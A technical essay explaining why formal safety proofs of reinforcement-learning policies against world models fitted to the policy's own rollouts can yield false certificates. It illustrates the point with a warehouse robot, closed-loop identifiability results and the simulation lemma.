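# Verifying a policy against a world model learned from its own behaviour

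## What does a safety proof about a learned model prove?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Engineers apply it to integrated circuits, device drivers and communication protocols, where testing can reach only a small part of the possible behaviour. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard procedure, which takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The procedure returns a yes or a no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

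The first difficulty in verifying an AI system is often modelling its environment. An engineer who verifies a device driver can write down what the operating system around it may do, but nobody can write down everything that traffic in a warehouse or on a city street may do. The engineer may therefore learn a model of the traffic from data, and one convenient source is the AI system itself, at work. The process is then circular, because the system's behaviour generates the data used to build the model against which the system is certified. A proof based on such a model can be mathematically flawless, but what it implies about the real warehouse or street depends on assumptions that the proof does not contain.

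### Basic terms

For a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse, the standard mathematical description of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A state might include the robot's position, its speed and what is near it, and an action might be to brake or to turn left. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the robot takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

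A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its action in each state. It is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions. The policy's visitation distribution describes how often each state and action occurs over many rollouts, and some never occur. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy has no fixed distribution of inputs, because its actions help determine which states it meets next.

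A world model is a learned approximation of how the environment responds to actions. It predicts what follows from a given state and action, whereas a policy takes a state and returns an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for both compact models of a few control variables and systems that generate video of possible futures.

A specification is the precise safety property to be proved, for instance "the probability of a crash during one delivery is below 0.1%". A verifier is a procedure that proves or refutes that a policy meets the specification in a given model, so its result holds only relative to that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which aims to equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, also defines the verifier's certificate as relative to the world model.

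Some verifiers need no world model. Marzari and colleagues describe a large family of step-wise methods, which check single decisions, such as whether the network ever chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead and the sensor readings are slightly off. Such a check involves only the policy, so it can't establish where the robot will be ten seconds later. Verifying a claim about crashes over a whole delivery also requires the environment's dynamics, which most of the methods in the survey assume are already known, exactly or to a good approximation.

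### The loop, step by step

The engineers first run the policy and store the rollouts. These are on-policy data: the policy that generated them is the one awaiting verification.

Next they fit a world model to the stored transitions. The simplest way is to count outcomes. If the robot braked 200 times in some state and stopped within a metre 190 times, the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.95. For large state spaces, a neural network estimates the probabilities instead, with parameters that make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. If no rollout contains a given state and action, there is nothing to count. The network still returns a prediction, but that prediction depends on the network's architecture and the training data for other states and actions.

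The verifier then works out how the policy behaves in the model, for example its crash probability per delivery, and checks the result against the specification. If the result meets the specification, the engineers deploy the policy.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, implemented most of the process of verifying a policy against a model learned from its own behaviour. They ran a trained policy in an environment whose dynamics they treated as unknown, and used the recorded runs to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each state into a short code. This produced a small, finite Markov decision process (MDP) and a simplified version of the policy, which existing verification tools such as PRISM and Storm can process. They also bounded the difference between the small MDP and the real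 environment. Because a global error, which covers the entire state space, is often infeasible to measure in practice, as they point out, they used a local error, the average distance between true and modelled next-state probabilities over the states and actions that the policy visits. This makes the guarantee measurable, but it also makes it depend on which states and actions that one policy visits, and how often.

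Robot testing currently uses a looser version of the loop. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) studies learned world models as substitutes for running a robot policy on real hardware, which takes hours of human supervision. The substitutes should preserve the relative success and failure of different policies. The benchmark data include demonstrations by human operators and rollouts from several saved versions of the policies. The result is an evaluation rather than a proof, but the model still depends on policy-generated data, though somewhat less because of the human demonstrations.

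### Three lines of argument

The step from the model to the warehouse has this form:

1. The policy meets the specification in the model.
2. The model matches the environment wherever the specification depends on it.
3. So the policy meets the specification in the environment.

The proof supplies only line 1. Computer scientists have long taught this. Katoen's *Lecture #1 of Model Checking* (2007) tells students that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system" and recommends testing the finished product as an essential complement.

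Katoen also lists thoroughness on improbable scenarios as an advantage of formal methods. Testing mostly exercises the probable scenarios, whereas a verifier examines improbable branches just as thoroughly. This helps when an engineer has written the improbable branches into the model from knowledge of the system, but learning the model from rollouts can remove the advantage. The verifier still examines every branch in the model, but the numbers on the rare ones rest on very little data or none, and the search doesn't cover behaviour missing from the model.

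Line 2 requires less than a perfect replica. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. A crash specification, for example, does not depend on the colour of the walls. They also give a simple graded version of the requirement. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 90%. To use the formula, someone has to supply ε, and a value measured on one policy's rollouts describes only the states that policy visits.

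So the evidence for line 2 depends on the policy. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) calls the controller and the process that generates the data "inextricably intertwined". *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) says the mismatch between a fitted model and the true system remains hard to quantify even when researchers set out to study it.

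The proof shows that its conclusion holds if the model matches the environment in the relevant places. This argument is not circular, because the conclusion is not among its premises. The policy determines which states and actions enter the data, but the environment determines what follows them. If the robot drives down a corridor 10,000 times, the outcomes are as real as if a person had steered. The data are therefore genuine evidence, but only about the situations the policy selected.

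The argument can be truly circular, though. Wing (2020) explains in *Trustworthy AI* that verifying a learned system requires assumptions about unseen data, and these may be the same assumptions used to build the system. A modeller might assume that an unvisited passage behaves like the visited ones, build this into the model, and then cite the absence of crashes in the model as evidence that the passage is safe. To avoid this, Wing suggests checking the assumptions by a different method, such as statistical tools, or starting from a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it in rounds.

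### The corridor and the shortcut

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives an example of a safety prediction that the data doesn't support. A package-delivery agent trains in the main corridor of a warehouse and later identifies a rarely visited shortcut as a high-reward route. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the data drive through it.

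The numbers in this example are invented. The robot's policy is to take the main corridor, where for simplicity no crashes happen, in reality or in the model. On each run, it has a 0.00001 probability of slipping into the shortcut. Runs through the shortcut end in a crash 30% of the time, but the model's learned crash rate there is 0%.

The model can contain this error even if the data are collected correctly. The chance of no slip in 10,000 runs is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. If no run through the shortcut is recorded, a learning method that treats the shortcut like any other corridor will give it a 0% chance of a crash. Even a recorded slip would probably not correct this, because 70% of slips end without a crash. The chance that 10,000 runs contain no crash in the shortcut is about 97%.

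The verifier checks the specification "crash probability below 0.1%". In the model, the crash probability is 0.00001 × 0 = 0, so the verifier proves that the specification holds. In the real warehouse, it is 0.00001 × 0.3 = 0.000003, or three crashes per million runs, which is still less than 1/300 of the limit. For a policy that always takes the shortcut, the verifier also computes a crash probability of 0 and returns "safe", but the true probability is 0.3, which is 300 times the limit. This is a false certificate, a verdict of "safe" for a policy that is unsafe in the real environment.

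The choice of specification matters as much as the choice of policy. If the engineers had asked for a proof that the robot never crashes, the verifier would have produced one too, but the claim would have been false even for the robot that keeps to the corridor.

### Three cases

In the simplest case, the policy and the conditions both stay the same. The robot keeps driving as it did when the engineers recorded it, so its visitation distribution doesn't change. The model is badly wrong about the shortcut, but that error has a weight of 0.00001 in the result. The proof's conclusion is true, though it may add little to 10,000 recorded runs without a crash. But it is a substantial assumption that the conditions stay the same. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes a shift caused by a policy from a change in the environment itself. If the warehouse manager reroutes the forklifts through the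 main corridor, the old data are misleading even if the robot's policy hasn't changed.

In another case, the engineers change the policy after fitting the model, perhaps to make deliveries faster. Ross and Bagnell explain why this tends to be worse than a random change. Where data are scarce, the model may rate an action as much better than it is, and optimising a policy in that model favours such actions. An optimiser will select a shortcut that saves time and shows no crashes in the model. If the engineers then verify the new policy in the old model, their safety proof relies on the same error that led the optimiser to choose the shortcut.

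A proof can also cover more states than the data did, even when the policy stays fixed. Control engineers often want a guarantee for every starting state in some region. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a forward-invariant set as a set of states where every trajectory that starts inside stays inside under a given controller. A barrier certificate is a common way to prove safety from many starting states at once. Samari and colleagues describe it as a function on the state space with a level that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. In the basic deterministic version, the function's value never rises along a trajectory, so no trajectory can get from the starting states to the unsafe ones.

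A set of 10,000 runs from one loading dock could yield a guarantee for the whole building, but the condition on the function must also hold inside the shortcut, where it depends on dynamics that no rollout has recorded. Suppose a technician changes the battery and switches the robot on at the entrance to the shortcut, or a fallen pallet blocks the corridor and the robot has to turn into the shortcut. The policy is the same, and the crash probability is 0.3. A claim about every starting state gives each state full weight, so the calculation no longer includes the factor of 0.00001 that kept the corridor robot within its limit.

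## What can a policy's own data reveal about its environment?

As long as the robot sometimes slips into the shortcut, more rollouts will eventually correct the model. At one slip per 100,000 runs, ten million runs would include about 100 slips and 30 crashes, and a model fitted to them would no longer give the shortcut a crash rate of 0%. But if the engineers install an interlock that stops the robot from ever turning into the shortcut, no number of runs will produce any evidence about the forklifts. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, which means that different environments would produce the same data, however much is collected.

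### Different environments, identical data

The construction is elementary. Take an environment and a policy, and pick a state and action that the policy never meets. Replace the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) at that one pair with any others. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, a rollout has the probability

P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

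The altered pair occurs in no possible rollout, so every possible rollout keeps its old probability. Those probabilities already sum to 1, so the alteration can't make any new rollout possible. The two environments therefore give every data set of this policy's rollouts the same probability, so no statistical method can use such data to tell them apart.

For example, two warehouses might be identical except that one has forklifts in its shortcut and the other's shortcut is empty. A policy that always takes the shortcut is unsafe in the first and safe in the second, and data from the corridor give no evidence about which warehouse the policy is in.

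The verdict on the corridor policy itself, from its usual starting point, must be the same in both warehouses, because its crash probability depends only on the distribution of its rollouts, which is the same in both.

A policy's own rollouts usually leave out most state-action pairs, because a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state. If a robot has five actions, even rollouts that visit every state in its building will contain at most a fifth of the pairs.

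### Two systems behind one controller

Control engineers met the same problem in linear systems, where the arithmetic is simple. Let x be the robot's distance from the centre line of the corridor, u the steering correction, and x′ the distance one step later. The true system is x′ = 1.2x + u, so without steering the distance grows by 20% at each step. The controller applies u = −0.7x, which gives x′ = 0.5x, so the distance halves at each step.

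Engineers who don't know the true values of a and b might fit a model of the form x′ = ax + bu. In their data u is always −0.7x, so every pair with a − 0.7b = 0.5 fits equally well. This includes the true values, a = 1.2 and b = 1, but also a = 0.9 and b = 4/7.

Now the engineers ask whether they can switch the controller off. With u = 0, the fitted model gives x′ = 0.9x, so they can validly prove that the robot's distance from the centre line shrinks towards zero in the model. In reality x′ = 1.2x, and after 13 steps the distance is more than ten times its starting value, whereas the model predicts about a quarter of it.

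A controller that steers too hard can also get a false certificate. With the controller u = −kx, the true system settles only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2, but the model settles for every k from 0 to about 3.3. At k = 3, the real robot would swing from side to side, with each swing 80% larger than the last.

Bumps in the floor would not help, because even if they pushed the robot to every possible x, u would still be −0.7x each time. *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) gives the general result for linear systems with random disturbances, where a controller relies on least-squares estimates. It divides the combinations of state and input into excited directions, along which information accumulates without limit, and unexcited ones. Except for a negligible set of true systems, the estimates converge, and any remaining error lies entirely in the unexcited directions.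 In the steering example, the only excited direction is (1, −0.7). The model's error in (a, b) is (−0.3, −0.429), at right angles to that direction. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) states that under a fixed linear feedback, observing the states allows at most "closed-loop identification", which here means learning the number 0.5.

The harm a wrong model does depends on how it is used. *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems* (van Schuppen, 1994) distinguishes the "real" system, which is the actual plant with a controller designed from the estimate, from the "imaginary" system, which is the estimated plant with the same controller. Closed-loop data can at best make the two match. If the aim is to halve the distance at each step, the wrong model gives k = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.571 = 0.7, which also halves the distance in the real system. Engineers call this pole placement, and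 van Schuppen proves that it is enough for the two systems' data to match when the controller observes the full state.

They are not enough for linear quadratic control, which minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared corrections. With equal weights, the best k is about 0.79 for the true steering system and 0.62 for the model. Van Schuppen conjectures that a match suffices exactly when the closed loop's output determines the objective's value. By that criterion, the data can support the claim that the robot stays near the centre line under this controller, but not the claim that it would stay there without the controller.

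### Why continued learning can stop at a wrong model

So far the engineers have fitted the model once. To try to avoid the problem, they could refit it after every step and update the controller to match. *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) analyses this procedure. The transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter α from a finite list of candidates, and each candidate has a control law φ(α) chosen in advance. At every step the procedure finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, the candidate that makes the recorded transitions most probable, and applies its control law.

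Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimates converge to some candidate α*. If α₀ is the true parameter, the limit satisfies

P(s′ | s, a; α*) = P(s′ | s, a; α₀) whenever a is the action that φ(α*) takes in state s.

The model's predictions are therefore correct for the actions the final controller takes. The theorem doesn't show that α* = α₀, and it doesn't constrain the model's predictions for other actions.

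A policy's own data can leave it permanently with the wrong model, as an invented example shows. A delivery robot has two candidate models of a side passage. In the "quiet" model, 20% of trips through the passage are delayed, and in the "busy" model 80% are. The control law for "quiet" sends the robot through the passage, and the law for "busy" sends it through the main corridor. The passage is in fact quiet, and the robot tries it first. There is a 20% chance that this first trip is delayed, which would make the likelihood of "busy" four times that of "quiet" and switch the robot to the corridor. The two models agree about the corridor, so each later trip multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor. The ratio stays at four to one, and the robot never collects the data from the passage that could correct the error.

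Campi and Kumar report that in linear systems, too, least-squares estimates can converge to a false candidate with positive probability, which results in a strictly worse controller. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) explains that this happens because the controller settles as the estimate settles, and exploration stops.

The limiting model can underestimate the best attainable reward but cannot overestimate it, provided each candidate model is paired with the policy that earns the most reward under it. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) retraces the argument, which Kumar and Becker made in 1982. In the limit, the final policy earns the same reward in the model as in reality, because the two agree on everything the policy does. That reward is the best attainable in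 the model, but another policy might earn more in reality. If the model had overrated the side passage enough to favour it, the robot would have gone there and collected data that corrected the error.

This offers limited reassurance about safety. The model is corrected only when the robot tries the overrated route, which would cause crashes in the forklift warehouse. The correction also applies only to routes that look rewarding. A passage that is both slow and dangerous could remain in the model as slow and safe, since the robot has no reason to enter it. Finally, the correction depends on continued refitting, which doesn't happen when engineers fit a model once and then use it to certify a new policy.

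*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a game-theoretic equivalent of Borkar and Varaiya's limit. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and the beliefs are correct along the path that play takes. However often the players repeat the game, they observe nothing that contradicts their beliefs, which may still be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, a player who mistakenly fears a price war may never enter a market, and so never learn that the fear was mistaken. The fitted parameter corresponds to the beliefs and the control law to the best response, although the robot's environment need not contain other players.

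The Lucas critique is the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one government policy may fail when the government changes that policy. Switching off the steering controller because of data collected while it was running is the same mistake. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, trace both the critique and self-confirming equilibrium to false beliefs about what would happen off the observed path of play.

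### Varying the inputs

The classical remedy is to disturb the system deliberately. Frankpitt (2001), in *Estimation of hidden Markov models for partially-observed, risk-sensitive, control problems*, traces the idea to the control theorist Feldbaum, who saw that a controller for an unknown system has to weigh what it loses by gathering information against what it loses by acting on a poor model. Feldbaum, or his translator, called this "dual control" and compared varying the inputs to a ship taking soundings.

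The standard condition on the inputs is persistent excitation. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković define it in *Informative data* for a vector of signals ψ: the long-run average of ψψᵀ must be positive definite. This means that every fixed weighted sum of the signals, except the one with all weights zero, must have a positive long-run average square. The steering data fail this test because the weighted sum 0.7x + u is 0 at every step.

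Adding a small random input d, which engineers call dither, makes it possible to estimate a and b separately. The controller becomes u = −0.7x + d, so 0.7x + u equals d instead of zero, and with enough data only a = 1.2 and b = 1 fit, though this can take many steps. After N steps, the standard error of b is roughly the ratio of the size of the random disturbances to the size of the dither, divided by √N. Dither a tenth as large as the disturbances gives a standard error of 0.1 after 10,000 steps, and dither a hundredth as large needs a million steps to reach the same standard error.

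Dither is not always necessary. For linear models in which the next value depends on past values, past inputs and noise, Gevers and colleagues give the exact condition under which data from a fixed linear controller are enough to identify the model. The controller must be complex enough relative to the model. If it isn't, an outside signal must contain enough frequencies to make up the difference.

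The rule u = −0.7x is slightly too simple for its data to determine both a and b in the steering model, but adding a constant push c is nearly always enough to fix this. The data then follow x′ = (a − 0.7b)x + bc. As long as bumps in the floor keep x varying, the intercept gives b and the slope then gives a.

If a fixed controller has some memory, the engineers can find a and b without adding a push or running any other experiment. Suppose it applies u = −0.4x − 0.3x₋₁, where x₋₁ is the distance one step earlier. The data then follow x′ = (a − 0.4b)x − 0.3b·x₋₁. The engineers measure the two coefficients as 0.8 and −0.3, so b must be 1 and a must be 1.2. With the controller switched off, the distance would therefore grow by 20% each step.

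Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a system with one input, one output, noise-free linear feedback and no outside signal. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, show that systems with many inputs can be identified without varying every reference signal, which some engineers had believed necessary. They also show that if the controller is complex enough, identification again requires no outside signal. Adding one still shortens the time needed to reach a given accuracy.

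These results depend on which models are considered. A lecture from Linköping University gives two conditions for a standard fitting method to work on feedback data: the data must be informative, and the model structure must be flexible enough to describe the true system. In the constant-push example, if the corridor floor might slope by an unknown amount, the engineers can no longer read b from the intercept, because the slope also contributes to it.

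When each state-action pair in a Markov decision process has its own transition probabilities, unrelated to those of other pairs, they can be learned only by visiting that pair repeatedly, however complex the controller is. Frankpitt therefore treats persistent excitation in finite-state models as a condition on the policy, which must keep the resulting Markov chain primitive. This means that after some fixed number of steps, the chain could be in any state, whichever state it started from.

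*An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) describes the requirement that states and actions occur often enough as a mild assumption, which a little random noise in the choice of action can satisfy. That is reasonable for a model with a few parameters, but much less so for a model of a building. If the robot reaches the shortcut only by making five wrong turns in a row, each with a probability of 1%, it gets there on average once in ten billion attempts. Sending it there on purpose would be quicker, but would need separate safeguards because the place might be dangerous.

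Randomness can also enter through the choice of model. In *Strong consistency of a modified maximum likelihood estimator for controlled Markov chains* (1980), Doshi and Shreve modified the refitting procedure so that at each step it picks at random among the candidates whose likelihood is close to the maximum and applies that candidate's control law. They proved that this identifies the true parameter under weaker conditions than any earlier method. In the side-passage example, the likelihood of "quiet" stays at a quarter of that of "busy". If the procedure counts that as close, the robot will keep returning to the passage now and then, and the delays it records will show which candidate is right. But random picking can't distinguish between two candidates if no candidate's control law ever takes an action whose outcome they predict differently.

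Kumar and Becker's own remedy was to favour candidate models whose predicted reward is higher. The bias was strong enough to overcome the pessimism of maximum likelihood but weak enough to preserve Borkar and Varaiya's closed-loop match. Mete and colleagues show that the limiting policy is then optimal in the real system, even if the model is wrong about actions that the optimal policy avoids.

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, apply the idea to neural networks. Agents such as DreamerV3 collect data with their current policy, fit a world model to the data and improve the policy inside that model. The researchers argue that separating model fitting from policy improvement exposes these agents to the same closed-loop problem. They added a term to DreamerV3's training that nudges predicted transitions towards higher rewards. On Atari100K, a benchmark of Atari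 games, this raised the mean score from 97% to 153% of the human reference level. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, DreamerV3 reached the same score with and without the added term after 40 million samples.

Those scores measure reward. They are evidence that the original agents explored too little, but little evidence of how accurate the predictions are for actions the agent gave up. Verification also needs the opposite bias from exploration. A model biased towards good outcomes is useful for deciding where to look next, but it can produce false certificates in a safety proof.

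### What assumptions add

Predictions about places the policy never visits must rest on an assumption that links those places to visited ones. The strongest classical example is Mandl's 1974 condition, restated by Mete and colleagues, that any two candidate models must differ at every state and action. The policy then gathers evidence against every wrong candidate whatever it does, and maximum likelihood finds the true model. The condition fails even for two slot machines with separate unknown payout rates, because playing one gives no information about the other.

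Shared parameters can bring a model closer to Mandl's condition. If the whole warehouse has the same floor, one friction coefficient governs braking everywhere, so data from braking in the corridor helps predict braking in the shortcut. Physical laws similarly allow predictions beyond the data. Under constant friction, braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that stops in half a metre from 1 metre per second should need two metres from 2 metres per second, even if it has never driven that fast.

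An engineer might make the weaker assumption that the crash probability varies smoothly, changing by at most 0.05 for every metre the robot moves. If the probability is 0 at the entrance to the shortcut, it is at most 0.05 one metre inside and at most 0.5 ten metres inside. Even the first bound is 50 times the 0.1% limit in the specification. The assumption may also be false, because crash risk can jump at a doorway that forklifts use.

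The policy's own data can refute such assumptions but cannot confirm them where the policy hasn't been. The engineers will notice if braking distances in the corridor don't fit the friction law. They won't notice if the law holds in the corridor but fails on an oil patch in the shortcut, because the rollouts are identical with or without the oil patch. Bazanella and colleagues call the model structure "entirely a user choice". The user may have excellent grounds for that choice, such as centuries of experiments on friction, but they come from outside the rollouts.

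A controller can work even when it relies on a wrong assumption. Borkar and Varaiya (1982), in *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains*, extended their analysis to the case where the true parameter is not among the candidates. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) recount a 1985 result in which the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters and the regulator still converges. If the true parameters are (1.2, 1), the estimates might converge to (2.4, 2) or (0.6, 0.5). An engineer who judged the model by the regulator's performance would find nothing wrong with it. But with the control input at zero, (0.6, 0.5) predicts that x shrinks by 40% a step, when it actually grows by 20%.

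## What does the proof add if the policy and its conditions stay the same?

A proof about a learned model is most reliable when the engineers deploy the same policy they recorded, from the usual starting point, in an unchanged warehouse. The data then come from the right distribution, and the engineers know most about the places where the robot will spend most of its time. Even so, the model will be slightly wrong at many steps, and these errors can add up over a run. The engineers could also skip the model and count crashes in their rollouts, so the proof is worth doing only if it gives them information that the count can't.

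### From errors per step to errors per run

The simulation lemma is the standard result on how such errors add up. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh and derive a tighter version. The lemma concerns a policy's value, the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a little below 1. Rewards count appreciably over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, called the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in this case.

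The lemma measures the model's error at one step by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that in every state the modelled distribution of the next state is within ε of the true one, and the modelled reward is within ε_R of the true one. The true and modelled values of the policy then differ by at most

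ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

With exact rewards and γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 99 on a scale with a maximum of 100. An ε of 0.1 gives a bound of 990, which provides no information because it exceeds that maximum.

Lobel and Parr explain the excess. The usual proof allows the model to misplace a further ε of the total probability at every step, so after 1/ε steps it has misplaced more than there is. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. At each step at least 1 − ε of the remaining overlap survives, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ is left after t steps, which is the same expression that Dalrymple and colleagues use for a model that may be wrong at each step. Summing over all steps gives the bound

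1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The bound is about 50 for ε = 0.01 and about 91 for ε = 0.1. Lobel and Parr show by example that no smaller bound is possible. In their example, the system stays forever in a state with reward 1, but the model has a probability ε at each step of moving to a state with reward 0 and staying there.

The lemma also applies to crash probabilities if a crash at step t counts as γᵗ. On this 0-to-1 scale, the tight bound becomes γε/(1 − γ + γε). To certify a limit of 0.1% with γ = 0.99, the engineers would need an ε of about 0.00001, even if no crash ever happens in the model.

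The limit on the model's error, ε, would also have to hold in every state, and on-policy data can't establish that. If the warehouse shortcut is a single step with a 30% chance of a crash and the model's estimate is 0%, then ε is at least 0.3, and the bound is 0.97 for a corridor robot whose true crash probability is 0.000003.

### Errors averaged over the policy's own visits

A second version of the argument replaces the largest error by the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits. Call this average L_P, and let D be the average gap, over the same visits, between the true and the modelled crash probability. The model's error at the next step adds at most L_P to the gap on average. The rest of the gap is whatever gap exists at the state after that. If the engineers treat their runs as one endless run with restarts, the next state follows the same visitation distribution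 as the current one, so the average gap there is D again. Both terms lie one step ahead and carry a factor γ:

D ≤ γ(L_P + D), and therefore D ≤ γL_P/(1 − γ).

Only the step from D to D requires an unchanged policy, because another policy would move the robot to states with a different average error.

For the corridor robot, this bound is far below the limit of 0.1%. If a run takes 100 steps, the robot spends one step in ten million in the shortcut. The error of 0.3 there adds 0.00000003 to the average error, and multiplying by 99 gives about 0.000003, or 0.0003%.

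### A model small enough to verify

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez built their learned models around this averaged bound. Their 2021 version trained the model to make the recorded runs probable, an objective indirectly linked to the bound. Their *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) put the quantities in the bound directly into the training objective, and training became up to ten times faster.

As in 2021, they record runs of a trained policy and use an encoder network to compress each state into a short code, here 9 bits for the simplest benchmark and 14 for the largest. The encoder copies the labels that matter for the specification, such as "unsafe angle", into bits set aside for them, so a safe state and an unsafe one never share a code. Another network learns the probability of each next code given the current code and action. A third learns a simplified policy that chooses its action from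 the code alone.

The training objective includes a Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Minimising it brings the behaviour of the simplified policy in the model close to that of the original policy in the environment. Delgrange and colleagues then verify only the simplified policy, so engineers who rely on the proof have to deploy that policy instead of the original network.

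Two averages over the simplified policy's own visits in the real environment, the local losses, describe the fit. The transition loss is L_P as above, but for the next code instead of the next state, and the reward loss L_R is the average difference between real and modelled rewards. The resulting guarantee is

average bisimulation distance ≤ (L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ).

The bisimulation distance between a state and its code is the largest difference between their values across a broad family of discounted properties, so a single bound on this distance covers many specifications. For properties that depend only on labels, such as crashes, Delgrange and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that the L_R term drops out of the bound, leaving γL_P/(1 − γ).

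### What the reported figures imply

The 2023 experiments cover five small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, swinging up a two-link arm, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a pendulum. For each, Delgrange and colleagues computed the discounted probability that the policy fails before the episode ends. The table lists their figures alongside the bound γL_P/(1 − γ) at their discount factor of 0.99.

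| Benchmark | States in the model | Transition loss | Bound on the error | Failure probability in the model | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 | 3.71 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 | 2.22 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 | 4.33 |

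A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so an error bound of 39.6, or even 13, rules nothing out. The computed failure probability of 3.2% for CartPole is correct for the 512-state model, but the bound allows any failure probability in the real environment. The transition loss would have to fall to about 0.01 for the bound to rule anything out.

The papers' own discussion is more optimistic. In 2021 Delgrange and colleagues reported transition losses between 1/5 and 3/5 and wrote that these values bound the expected bisimulation distance. Read literally, that leaves out their inequality's factor of γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99. According to the 2023 appendix, the guarantee means that the probabilities of reaching given states are close in the model and the environment. That would follow if the losses were small, but the losses in the table are too large to support it.

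They point out that the measured loss can overstate the true one. They can observe only one outcome at a time, not the real distribution of next codes, so they record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that outcome. If the environment tosses a fair coin and the model gives each side a probability of 0.5, the measured loss is 0.5 and the true loss is 0. This can't explain much of the CartPole figure, though, because CartPole's physics is deterministic between restarts, and when only one outcome is possible the two losses are equal.

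The coarseness of the codes is a more likely cause. Suppose the pole takes ten steps to cross a region in which every state has the same code. The model can only give a fixed chance of leaving at each step, say 0.1. It is then wrong by 0.1 on nine of the steps and by 0.9 on the tenth, an average of 0.18, which gives a bound of almost 18. Yet the model's average crossing time is correct. So a model with a large loss may still be good enough for a given purpose, but the bound can't show that it is.

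The last column of the table is more encouraging. It gives the difference between the policy's discounted reward in the model and its average reward in real runs from the usual starting state. If rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2, as the theory assumes, values range from −50 to 50, and the differences are at most about 4% of that range. But this comparison tests average reward rather than the failure probability, and the evidence comes from the real runs, not the bound.

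The failure probabilities are also discounted, so at γ = 0.99 a failure after 200 steps counts as only 0.13 of a failure. An engineer who wants the undiscounted probability of a crash during a delivery needs a γ closer to 1, which makes the bound even larger.

### Why rare states get worse bounds

The average error can be small even when the error in a rarely visited state is large. If the average error is L and a state accounts for a fraction p of all visits, the error in that state can be as large as L/p. This is why the bounds of Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez for individual states contain 1/p. In the shortcut example, an average error of 0.00000003 is compatible with an error of 0.3 in a state that accounts for one step in ten million.

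Even the starting state is rare in this sense, because the robot is there only once per run. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error at the start by L_P/(p(1 − γ)), where 1/p is the average length of an episode. For runs of 100 steps, this is about 100 times the average bound. The corridor robot would still be within its limit, since 0.0003 is below 0.001, but a policy with a transition loss of 0.4 would not.

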